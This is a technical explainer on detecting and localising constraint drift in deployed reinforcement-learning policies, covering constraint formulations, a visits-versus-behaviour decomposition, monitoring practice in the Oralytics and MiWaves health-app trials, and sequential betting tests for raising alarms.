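# Detecting constraint drift in deployed reinforcement-learning policies: finding the states and action dimensions where behaviour breaks its constraints

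## Policies, constraints and how behaviour drifts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward later. Researchers have applied it to robots, cars, data-centre cooling and insulin dosing. Training produces a *policy*, a learned rule that maps each situation to an action. The reward rarely covers everything the operators care about, so they also state *constraints*, which are conditions the policy must meet even when breaking them would increase the reward. For instance, a robot arm must stay below a certain torque, and a vehicle must keep its distance from people.

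A policy can meet its constraints at release and break them months later. *Constraint drift* is a rise, after deployment, in how often or how badly behaviour breaks a stated constraint. To detect it, operators need a *monitor*, a procedure that observes the running policy and reports violations. To correct it, they also need *localisation*, which means finding the states, steps or parts of an action where violations arise. Engineers can then retrain the policy where it fails and leave the rest of its behaviour alone.

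### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything in the history that affects what happens next.

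For example, a policy might control a delivery cart that carries parcels around a hospital campus. Ten times a second, the cart reads its state, which includes its position, heading, speed and distance to the nearest person. The policy returns an action made up of a target speed and a steering angle, each of which is an *action dimension*. The cart earns reward for parcels that arrive on time, which favours speed, but it must drive slowly among pedestrians. Other systems have more dimensions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses the "half-cheetah", a standard simulated running robot whose state has 17 numbers and whose action has six, one torque for each joint.

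A running policy visits some states more often than others. The *visitation distribution* d(s) is the share of time it spends in state s. This depends on the policy. For example, a cart that steers towards the main entrance will meet more people than one that takes the service road. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat this dependence as the main difference from ordinary machine learning: a policy has no fixed set of inputs, because its actions help determine which inputs come next.

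### Three kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common mathematical forms of constraint. To detect drift, it is enough to distinguish limits at every step, limits on an expected total, and rules over time.

**A limit at every step** has the form

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ for every step t,

where c is a cost function and ξ a threshold. For the cart, let c be its actual speed whenever a person is within three metres, and zero otherwise, with ξ = 1 metre per second. One record of one moment is enough to decide whether the cart has broken this limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use the same form for temperatures and pressures in a data centre, with a separate ceiling for each measured quantity. The threshold may also vary with time, as when the speed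 limit changes along a road. Such limits are easy to check and hard to guarantee. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out, the policy has to stay inside the safe region at every step whatever chance does, and engineers often leave the enforcement to a separate safety filter.

**A limit on expected total cost** has the form

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ,

where E is the average over many runs and the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. A Markov decision process together with such costs and limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It is probably the most popular formulation, in part because the cost has the same mathematical shape as the reward, so that existing training algorithms extend to it. For the cart, let c be 1 in each step in which it goes too fast near a person and 0 otherwise. A delivery takes five minutes,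 or 3,000 decisions, and the operator allows 20 such steps per delivery on average (with γ = 1).

This limit applies to an average, so a cart with 20 fast steps in every delivery meets it, and so does one that never speeds in 19 deliveries out of 20 but speeds through a crowd for 400 steps, or 40 seconds, in the twentieth. An operator who wants to limit the chance of *any* violation has to choose the cost accordingly, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to do this. Suppose a run has T + 1 steps and the chance of any unsafe step should be at most δ. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T+1). Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ,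 because it can't be larger than the expected number. However, a policy can fail this cost limit even when its chance of a violation is below δ. For example, a cart that speeds for 100 steps in one delivery out of a hundred averages one unsafe step per delivery, which fails the limit for δ = 0.05, although 99% of its deliveries have no violation.

**A rule over time** concerns the order of events in a run, and it can carry exceptions. Suppose that the cart must stop when someone crosses its path and wait until the path is clear, except while a fire alarm is sounding, when it has to leave the corridor. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, the duty to wait reads

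G( crossing ∧ ¬alarm → (waiting W clear) ).

G means "at every step", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if that ever happens". The exception is an extra condition to the left of the arrow, and many social and ethical norms have this structure. The monitor needs a memory of earlier steps because a single snapshot may not show whether the cart has broken the rule. For example, the person may have stepped behind a pillar while the duty to wait continues. Marzari and colleagues' survey defines such a rule as violated if at least one run from an allowed starting state fails the formula. Checking this exhaustively takes a lot of computation, because the combined model of surroundings and rule can be exponentially larger than the model of the surroundings alone.

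The kind of constraint affects what counts as drift. Suppose the cart has broken its speed limit in 0.4% of its decisions since its first day, or 12 steps in a delivery of 3,000. That is well within the allowance of 20, but if the limit applies at every step, the cart has been in breach from the start. Drift is a rise in violations, so a monitor needs a baseline violation rate to compare against as well as a rule.

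### Four sources of drift

**Changed surroundings.** The transition function P changes when, for example, the hospital opens a new entrance and people start to walk where the road used to be empty, or when rain makes the paving slippery. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, call a change in transitions or rewards "model drift" and distinguish it from "concept drift" in supervised learning, where the relation between inputs and outputs changes.

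**Faulty sensors or actuators.** Dirt on the cart's distance sensor makes a person three metres away appear four metres away. Worn brakes delay the effect of a command to slow down. A single fault can affect both sensing and actuation. In the benchmark by Coursey and colleagues, removing a leg from the half-cheetah removes the readings from that leg, and commands to its joints no longer have any effect, although the policy still outputs six numbers.

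**A policy that is still being updated.** Some policies keep learning after release, and an update that improves one behaviour can damage another. Coursey and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of household tasks, with the same constraint throughout that it should not tip a coffee mug in its way. Under constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for constrained training, violations jumped when the task changed from closing a tap to pushing a button, and jumped again when the button task returned. Unfamiliar surroundings alone might explain the first jump, but the second is harder to explain this way because the arm had already trained on the button task. Coursey and colleagues take the second jump as evidence that the policy had forgotten the constraint.

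General protection against forgetting old skills does not solve this problem. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks. On the half-cheetah with a speed limit, adding it to an ordinary learner reduced the total cost per task only from about 7,400 to about 6,400. Also subtracting the cost from the reward reduced the total to about 390, but on the robot arm that variant completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for constrained policy optimisation.

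**A changed rule.** The hospital lowers the speed limit near people from 1 to 0.8 metres per second. A cart that has always passed people at 0.9 now breaks the limit nearly every time, although neither the cart nor the campus has changed. A monitor that still uses the old limit will miss these violations. According to *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers usually define constraints once and then treat them as fixed. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) instead adapts the constraints to the present and predicted context, which led to fewer violations than fixed constraints in a simulated motorway merge.

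Coursey and colleagues' formal definition of the problem allows transitions, rewards, costs and limits all to change from one period to the next. Under this definition, worn brakes count as a change in the transitions P, since the same command now has a different result. It still helps to keep the four sources apart because their remedies differ. If a sensor is dirty, for example, it should be cleaned rather than the policy retrained to compensate.

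### Why a frozen policy can drift

It is tempting to think that a policy with frozen parameters can't drift, since the same state will always produce the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. That much is true. But frozen parameters fix only π. In a process that has settled into a steady pattern, the visitation distribution satisfies

d(s′) = Σ d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

with the sum over all states s and actions a: the time spent in s′ equals the rate of arrivals there. The surroundings contribute P. If P changes, d generally changes too, and the policy may spend its days in states that were rare during training, where nobody has much evidence about how it acts. The consequences of an action can change as well, and so can the standard by which people judge it.

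Experiments on simulated diabetes treatment suggest how large the effect can be. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with eight constrained algorithms, each on a single simulated patient per group, and then ran them without retraining on patients who differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity. They measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed within the recommended range, with a target of more than 80%. Seven of the eight algorithms met the target on the training patient, but all seven missed it on the new patients, with drops of between 8 and 13 percentage points. Constrained policy optimisation, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The eighth algorithm was already below 40% on the training patient. The shift here is between patients, and a change over time in one patient may be smaller,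 but in both cases the policy's parameters stay fixed while the body's response to treatment differs.

Drift is easier to diagnose when the policy is frozen, because policy updates can't be the cause. Lee and Shim observe that if a fixed policy and its environment are both deterministic, new states indicate that the environment has changed. If transitions are random, new states can also appear by chance, so inferring a change requires statistics.

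A policy that adapts can also violate its constraints. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the surroundings change faster than the policy can learn, violations may occur while it is still learning.

### Splitting a rise into visits and behaviour

The violation rate can rise because the policy spends more time in states where it has always tended to break its constraints, or because it breaks them more often in states where it used to comply. Simple algebra separates these two causes.

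Let v(s) be the chance that a decision in state s breaks the constraint. The violation rate is then the average of v over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits them: Σ d(s)v(s). Write d′ and v′ for the same quantities in a later period. The change in the rate is Σd′v′ − Σdv. Subtract and add Σd′v, and regroup:

Σd′v′ − Σdv = Σ(d′ − d)v + Σd′(v′ − v).

The term Σ(d′ − d)v is the part due to visiting different states, with the old violation chances held fixed, and Σd′(v′ − v) is the part due to acting differently in them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for predictive models, where the two parts correspond to a change in the inputs and a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs.

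To apply it to the cart, we group the cart's states into three kinds of place. The last two columns give the contributions in percentage points.

| Place | Time before | Time after | Violation chance before | Violation chance after | From visits | From behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 70% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Corridors | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Among pedestrians | 10% | 30% | 2% | 6% | 0.4 | 1.2 |

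Before the change the rate was 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.4%. Afterwards it is 0.2 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.0%. Of the rise of 1.6 points, visits account for (0.3 − 0.1) × 2% = 0.4 and behaviour for 0.3 × (6% − 2%) = 1.2. In a delivery of 3,000 decisions, the number of fast steps has gone from 12 to 60, three times the allowance. (Whether a rise in a real log is more than chance is a matter for statistical alarms.)

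The rows are at least as useful as the totals because they show that all of the rise comes from one kind of place, so retraining on open road would be wasted effort. Singh and colleagues make the same argument with a hospital model whose accuracy is 85% at one site and 83% at another. The small overall difference may hide a large one in some group of patients, and a correction aimed at that group is less likely to disturb what already works.

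The split needs some care in use.

First, the split depends on the order of the calculation. If the change in visits is weighted by the new violation chances and the change in behaviour by the old visits, visits account for 0.2 × 6% = 1.2 points and behaviour for 0.1 × 4% = 0.4, the reverse of the split above. The results differ because 0.8 points come from the interaction of the two changes, the extra time among pedestrians multiplied by the extra risk there, and the formula above assigns all of this to behaviour. That convention is reasonable if the new visiting pattern will persist, because the behaviour term is then the reduction in violations that a return to the old violation chances would bring. Anyone who reports such a split should state the order, and perhaps the overlap too.

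It also requires states that occur in both periods. If the cart now uses a ramp that did not exist before, there is no old violation chance for the ramp. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this in predictive models by comparing behaviour only on inputs common to both periods. Its decomposition has one term for the step from the old inputs to the shared ones, one for the change in behaviour on the shared inputs, and one for the step from the shared inputs to the new ones.

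"Behaviour" here covers more than the policy's choice of actions. The violation chance in a state is v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s, a), summed over the actions, where q(s, a) is the chance that action a in state s breaks the constraint. A policy update changes π, while worn brakes or a stricter rule change q and raise the behaviour term even when the policy issues the same commands as before. Coarse groups of states can also mislead. If "among pedestrians" used to mean a few people on a wide path and now means a dense crowd, the group's violation chance rises although no individual state has become more dangerous.

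Finally, the two parts are not independent causes, because the distribution of states shifts whenever the policy does. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for keeping policy updates safe, starts from this circular dependency. Suppose an update leads the cart to take a short cut across the hospital forecourt. The steering decision happens on open road and breaks no rule there. The table records it as 20 extra points of time among pedestrians, and so partly as "visits", although a change in behaviour produced it. The split still accounts for the change, but finding the cause requires tracing it back to earlier decisions.

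### Why a violation can appear after the decision that caused it

Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 metres per second towards a person standing in a corridor too narrow to swerve in. Its brakes can slow it by 0.5 metres per second each second, so it needs (2² − 1²) / (2 × 0.5) = 3 metres to slow to 1 metre per second. The limit applies within 3 metres of the person, so the cart must start braking 6 metres away. If it starts at 5 metres, it will cross the 3-metre line at about 1.4 metres per second even under full braking. The violation appears about 1.7 seconds, or 17 decisions, after the last moment the cart could have prevented it. The log therefore records the violation when the cart is already braking as hard as it can.

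Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) divides the whole state space into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe regions. People can usually list the unsafe states, but the irrecoverable ones depend on the system's dynamics, and Thomas and colleagues do not expect the engineer to know them. If the dynamics drift, more states can become irrecoverable. For example, if wear halves the cart's braking power, the cart needs six metres to slow down and has to begin at nine. A frozen policy that starts to brake at seven metres used to be safe with a metre to spare. Now it breaks the limit every time in this situation, although the list of unsafe states has not changed.

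How far back one must look depends on the system. For a vehicle, the stopping time is an upper bound. Dalal and colleagues argue that in many physical systems adjusting the action one or a few steps ahead is enough if the limit leaves some slack, though they concede that in general an action can have effects much later. The delay also gives a monitor time to act. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a monitor that predicts violations from the policy's own estimates of future reward, could identify unsafe runs about halfway through on three standard test problems, before the violation occurred.

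The delay complicates localisation because the state where a violation appears may be far from the state where the policy needs to decide differently. In the table above, the whole rise appears in the pedestrian areas. If the cart enters them too fast from the open road, retraining only on the states where violations appear would train the policy in situations where no action helps.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, observed a repair effort go wrong in this way. Their robot policies are programs written by a language model, so no reinforcement learning is involved, but it is just as difficult to find which step caused a failure. In one task, hanging up a wrench, the policy failed because it misjudged where the wrench's ring was before reaching for the final position. When the model received a report only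 at the end of each attempt, it kept rewriting the final reaching movement, where the failure was visible, and the policy reached 7% success on new instances. Reports on each robot motion raised success to 45%, and reports on each meaningful stage of the task, including perception, raised it to 90%. On a syringe-packing task, however, end-of-attempt reports did best, with 90% success against 50% for reports by stage. Averaged over five tasks, success was 25% with reports on whole attempts, 36% with reports on motions and 52% with reports on stages.

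## Health-app trials: monitoring a policy that keeps learning

Some phone apps use reinforcement learning to decide when to send health reminders. Reminders can help, but people who receive too many may stop reading them or leave the programme. Because people differ and their habits change, the algorithm keeps updating its policy while the app is in use. These updates are one of the four sources of drift, so a monitor has to check a policy that may differ from last week's.

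The teams behind two American clinical trials have described their monitoring in detail. In Oralytics, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles each used an app and a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days, between September 2023 and July 2024. In MiWaves, 122 cannabis users aged 18 to 25 each used an app for 30 days in spring 2024. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems.

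### One decision in Oralytics

Twice a day, one hour before a participant usually brushes, the Oralytics policy decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, set out the state, action and reward. The state holds the time of day (morning or evening), how well the participant has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they have received in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The action is 1 for a prompt and 0 for none. The reward is

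R = Q − C,

where Q is brushing quality in seconds and C is a cost for prompting. C is zero if the app sends nothing. A prompt incurs one charge if the participant has been brushing well and has had many prompts already, and another if the number of recent prompts passes a second threshold. The cost is needed because the algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that looks only at the immediate reward. Without C, it would ignore the chance that today's prompt makes next week's less effective.

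The algorithm estimates how much a prompt would raise the reward in the current state. This estimate is f(s)·β, where f(s) lists the features of the state and β their weights, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over β to express its uncertainty. The probability of a prompt is

π(s) = E[ ρ( f(s)·β ) ],

where the average runs over that distribution and ρ is an S-shaped curve between 0.2 and 0.8. The software then draws the action at random with this probability. Every Sunday the algorithm re-estimates β from the data of all participants so far. They all share one policy, so a corrupted record from one participant could change the prompts that everyone receives. MiWaves updates daily.

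### Limits on prompts, and the data to keep

The bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 apply at every step, and their purpose is mainly statistical. If the policy always sent a prompt in some state, analysts could not compare brushing with and without a prompt in that state.

Both teams also set upper and lower limits on the number of prompts. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same comparison, gives the thresholds. The Oralytics team treated it as a problem if a participant had received a prompt at all 14 decisions of the past seven days, or at none. The MiWaves team did so if a participant had received prompts at more than 80% of those decisions, or at fewer than 20%. It also checked whether more than 80% of all active participants, or fewer than 20%, had received a prompt at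 a single decision point.

A policy can respect the limit on probabilities and still often break the MiWaves limit on counts. More than 80% of 14 prompts means at least 12. If the policy sends each prompt independently with probability 0.5, a participant has a 0.65% chance of receiving 12 or more in a given week and a 0.006% chance of receiving all 14. At the permitted maximum of 0.8, these chances rise to 45% and 4.4%. Even at 0.5 throughout, 122 participants with four full weeks each would cross one of the two MiWaves limits about six times by chance (122 × 4 × 2 × 0.0065). Yet Trella and colleagues report that neither trial ever detected an unreasonable number of prompts. Perhaps the staff set chance crossings aside, or the software counted differently from the description. The thresholds have no stated false-alarm rate, but sequential tests can provide one.

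A clinical trial also has to produce usable data. For each decision, Oralytics stored the state, the action, the probability of choosing that action, the policy version, and the random seed, a number that lets the software repeat its random draw. An analyst can use these records to replay the decision exactly. Oralytics also stored brushing quality separately from the reward, because the trial's main analysis concerns brushing itself.

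*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a logging failure in HeartSteps, a trial that prompted people to be physically active. Step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision, so the algorithm used estimates. The system did not log the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so nobody can now reconstruct the states on which the policy made those decisions. A table of violations by state, like the one for the delivery cart, would put some of those decisions in the wrong rows.

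### Checks, grades and fallbacks

Every morning, the Oralytics system fetches the list of current participants and their latest brushing and app data, and checks that each request succeeds and returns data in a readable, correct format. It then forms each participant's state, computes the action probabilities and draws actions for the current day and all the participant's remaining decision points, so the phone always holds a backup schedule. For the first two weeks, the backup uses the current policy with the last known brushing average. After that, each prompt has probability 0.5. At the Sunday update, the system checks that the algorithm can read its stored data and compute new parameters.

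Both teams sorted problems into three grades:

- Red problems harm participants' experience or the usefulness of the data. Examples are too many prompts, or a failure to save a decision. They need immediate repair.
- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or from using its latest policy, for instance because the current state is missing. They are less urgent.
- Green problems are events that staff must document so that analysts can allow for them later. Every red or yellow problem stays on the green list until somebody has written it up.

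The developers received automatic emails about yellow problems. In Oralytics, staff checked the number of prompts by hand on a daily dashboard, because the team had too little time to automate this before the trial began. MiWaves automated the red checks as well, with emails to both staff and developers. Its staff also received a daily summary of each participant's prompts over the previous week. MiWaves had more than 60 yellow checks, compared with six in Oralytics. The broad Oralytics checks were quicker to build, but each alert took longer to investigate.

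A *fallback* is a procedure, fixed before the trial, that takes over when a step fails. Oralytics had three. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had stored. If the system could not build a personalised schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored the record but left it out of the update. In MiWaves, the central computer sent prompts with probability 0.5 when the algorithm did not respond, and kept using the last working policy when an update failed.

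A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one, since participants still receive prompts. Fallbacks don't work for every problem, because data that the database failed to save cannot be replaced, and staff learn of an excessive weekly count only after the prompts have gone out.

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) adds a different kind of check. The trial it describes, LowSalt4Life 2, prompts people with high blood pressure when they arrive at a restaurant or grocery store. The team grouped decisions by their assigned probability, in bins 0.05 wide, and compared the share of prompts sent in each bin with the bin's midpoint. Three bins deviated significantly, where chance alone would produce about one in 20, and the team judged this acceptable. Some of the deviation may come from the method, since the probabilities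 in a bin need not average to its midpoint. This check shows whether the software carries out the policy's probabilities, so a bad policy can pass it as easily as a good one.

### The faults that occurred

The table lists the main faults. The Oralytics participant counts come from *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

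| Fault | Reach | What took over | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: the algorithm's service crashed twice | 23 participants, then 24 | Schedule stored on the phone | Restart, available again the next day |
| Oralytics: lost connection to the database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 participants | Prompts with probability 0.5 | Restart; cause not found |
| Oralytics: app data missing or malformed | 2 participants, for 6 and 2 days | Records left out of updates | Fewer requests; corrected format |
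| Oralytics: blank schedules sent to phones | Only a small fraction of participants still had prompts scheduled | None reported | Fixed the next business day |
| MiWaves: one participant received another's decision | Some participants, at the start of the trial | None reported | Fixed within a day |
| MiWaves: no data from some travellers | Under 3% of decision points | Records left out of updates | Left as it was during the trial |
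| MiWaves: wrong time of day in the state | All later decisions of the participants affected | None reported | Fixed within two business days |
| MiWaves: computer ran out of memory, twice | Crashed the algorithm and its database | Last working policy, after a failed update | More memory and a new alert |

Automatic alerts caught the first three Oralytics faults. In one, as more participants joined, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a per-minute limit, and the replies came back empty. Staff found another fault, blank schedules, when the dashboard showed prompts for only a few participants. The central controller had not waited long enough for all the schedules to arrive. The algorithm had worked correctly, so a check on it alone would have missed the fault.

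The mix-up between participants in MiWaves began when staff removed some people who had enrolled fraudulently. Nobody passed the removals on to the algorithm, so its list of active participants no longer matched the real one. The wrong times of day arose when a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a self-report. The controller then skipped its tasks for that decision and returned no data, so the algorithm did not advance its record of the time of day, and every later value for that participant was wrong too. The developers added an explicit time label and, as Ghosh and colleagues report, gave the corrected software a new version number so that analysts can tell which version made each decision.

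The memory failures occurred because the algorithm and the controller shared one machine. After the second failure, the team added a red alert for low memory. It went off once later in the trial, and the team added memory before the system could crash again. In LowSalt4Life 2, the team routinely compared the algorithm's output with a locally computed version. This revealed a data-collection fault that appeared after a software update, and the team fixed it within days.

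Trella and colleagues had to exclude 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants from the analysis because an engineering problem had saved their data incorrectly. This was the trial's largest loss of data and a red problem under the teams' own grading, but it does not appear among the faults that the monitor caught.

### Faults in the policy, and what the monitors could not see

These faults all arose in servers, databases and the connections between programs, not in what the algorithm had learned. The mix-up between participants and the wrong times of day were the closest to faults in the learned policy, because the policy computed a proper probability for the wrong person or hour. The rule π(a | s) was intact, but its input s was wrong, so retraining would not have helped.

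This is weaker evidence for the learned policies than it may seem, because the monitors checked almost entirely for software faults. Trella and colleagues restrict the yellow grade to technological failures such as malformed inputs, and explicitly exclude poor starting values, shifts in the data and inefficient learning. Only a bug could trigger the check on probabilities, because the curve ρ is bounded between 0.2 and 0.8 whatever the algorithm has learned.

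A gradual change in who receives the prompts could pass unnoticed. Suppose the Oralytics policy at first prompts everyone at half of their decision points, then shifts over some months to 70% for people who brush poorly and 30% for an equal number who brush well. The total number of prompts stays the same. A participant at 70% receives all 14 prompts in a week with probability 0.7¹⁴, or 0.7%, so the Oralytics check would rarely raise an alert. The MiWaves check would raise one in about 16% of that participant's weeks. But each alert concerns one person, so somebody would have to notice that the alerts about too many prompts all concern poor brushers.

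Such a shift counts as constraint drift only if it breaks a rule the operators have stated, because the algorithm is meant to send prompts where they help. The shift would break a rule that every group must receive prompts at 40% or more of its decisions, for example, but the checks listed for the two trials include no rule about groups.

Slower mismatches can also develop between the app and its users. Oralytics participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and according to *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) the recorded times stayed fixed throughout. If someone started brushing two hours earlier, the prompt would arrive an hour after brushing, and every check on format, probability and number would still pass. In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward is whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues expect that people who have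 learned to choose low-salt food may stop needing the app, so the algorithm could send fewer reminders late in the trial than the team would like. They accepted this in advance, partly because frequent prompts are a burden.

*Did we personalize?* (2023) presents a resampling test, developed for HeartSteps, that helps to distinguish real changes in a policy from noise. Trella and colleagues applied it to 16 states in Oralytics. For each state, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no effect in that state, then compared the algorithm's real estimates with the simulated ones. The comparison showed that the algorithm had learned to favour prompts in the evening for people who brushed for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. It had also learned to avoid prompts in the morning for engaged people who already brushed for about 100 seconds. For poor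 brushers in the morning who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, the estimates rose similarly during the trial, but chance could explain the rise.

This analysis used a simulator built from the trial's data, so it came after the trial. Even with an earlier result, the team could not have retrained the policy freely, because the algorithm is part of the registered treatment and changing it midway makes it hard for other scientists to know what the trial tested. The Oralytics team planned to use the findings to redesign the algorithm for a second trial.

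## Sequential tests: deciding when violations have become more frequent

A *sequential test* monitors a live stream of data and can raise an alarm at any moment. Unlike the fixed thresholds in the health-app trials, it has a stated limit on the chance of a false alarm. To detect constraint drift, the data can simply be a record of whether each decision broke the constraint.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

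An ordinary significance test assumes the data will be tested only once. Suppose the operator of the delivery cart tests after every delivery whether the violation rate has risen above its baseline of 0.4%, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 deliveries, or about eight hours of driving, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. If each test instead uses all the data since release, successive tests overlap and false alarms build up more slowly, but a test repeated forever at the same significance level will eventually raise one even if nothing changes. The operator could divide the 1% among a fixed number of tests, but monitoring usually has no planned end.

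*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes a monitor for classifier data streams that compares recent data with older data and recommends one of two actions, depending on the kind of change. When changes were close to the detection threshold, repeated confidence intervals led to a recommendation in almost two thirds of runs, but these recommendations split nearly evenly between the two actions, so the choice of action was close to random.

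### A score that grows under drift

The alternative is to keep a running score, which statisticians describe as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each decision that violations have become more frequent. The bets have to be fair, meaning that as long as the violation chance is no higher than the baseline, the expected wealth after a bet is at most the wealth before it. A large increase in wealth is therefore evidence that the violation chance has risen.

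Suppose the cart's baseline violation rate is 0.4% and the suspected new rate is 2%. A *likelihood-ratio bet* multiplies the score by the outcome's probability under the new rate divided by its probability under the baseline rate. A violation multiplies the score by 0.02/0.004 = 5, and a decision without a violation multiplies it by 0.98/0.996, about 0.984. The bet is fair because the expected factor at the baseline rate is 0.004 × 5 + 0.996 × 0.98/0.996 = 1.

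*Ville's inequality*, published in 1939, gives a threshold for raising an alarm. If a non-negative score starts at 1 and never grows in expectation, the probability that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the score is a gambler's wealth, and the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Stopping can't raise the expected wealth above 1. If the gambler reaches 1/α with probability q, the expected wealth is at least q/α, so q can't be larger than α. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 1%, the operator sets the alarm to go off when the score reaches 100, and can check the score after every decision without weakening this bound.

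How long the alarm takes depends on the average growth of the score's logarithm. At a violation rate of 2%, this is

0.02 × ln 5 + 0.98 × ln 0.984 ≈ 0.0163 per decision.

The logarithm has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.61, which takes about 4.61/0.0163 ≈ 280 decisions, or 28 seconds of driving. The cart commits five or six violations in that time. (The true average is somewhat longer because the last violation usually carries the score past 100.)

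This assumes that drift begins when the score is 1. If the cart first behaves normally for a whole delivery, the score's logarithm falls by about 0.0097 per decision, or 29 in total, and recovering takes about 1,780 additional decisions. One remedy is to restart the score with each delivery, but the 1% bound then applies to each delivery rather than to the cart's lifetime. Another is to bet little or nothing while violations are rare.

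### One test per region

In the earlier example, the rise came from pedestrian areas, where the violation chance went from 2% to 6% and the cart's share of time rose from 10% to 30%. A separate test for these areas uses the factors 0.06/0.02 = 3 and 0.94/0.98. With three regions, the operator can keep the total false-alarm chance at 1% by allowing each test a third of that chance, which raises each threshold from 100 to 300.

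| Test | Change in violation rate | Threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions together | 0.4% to 2% | 100 | 280 decisions |
| Pedestrian areas, tested alone | 2% to 6% | 100 | 170 there, 570 overall |
| Pedestrian areas, as one of three regional tests | 2% to 6% | 300 | 210 there, 710 overall |
| All decisions, if only visits change | 0.4% to 0.8% | 100 | 2,970 decisions |

The pooled test is much faster because it counts the extra time among pedestrians as well as the extra risk there. For the same reason, it can raise an alarm when behaviour has not changed. If the cart merely spends more time among pedestrians, the overall rate rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. A bet tuned to 2% would miss this, since its score tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 1%. But a bet tuned to 0.8% raises an alarm after about one delivery. The regional tests keep their false-alarm bound however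 much the visits shift, because the chance of a violation within each region is unchanged. An alarm from one of them therefore points to a change in behaviour in that region.

But an operator who ran only the regional tests could miss a real breach. At 0.8%, the cart takes 24 fast steps per delivery, four more than its allowance. It therefore makes sense to run both the regional and pooled tests. If the operator splits the 1% four ways, the pooled alarm takes about 370 decisions to sound and the pedestrian alarm about 750.

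The regional tests work only if the operator has drawn the regions well, which is a problem in its own right.

### Monitoring a limit under unknown shift

In practice, nobody knows the new violation rate in advance. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, let the data set the size of the bet. Their method needs a loss zₜ between 0 and 1 at every step and a limit ε on its expected value. The score after t steps is

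Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)),

and the alarm goes off when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm bound. The *betting rate* λₜ lies between 0 and 1/ε, which keeps the score from going negative, and may depend only on earlier losses. The cart's likelihood-ratio bet is the case zₜ = 1 for a violation, ε = 0.004 and λ ≈ 4.

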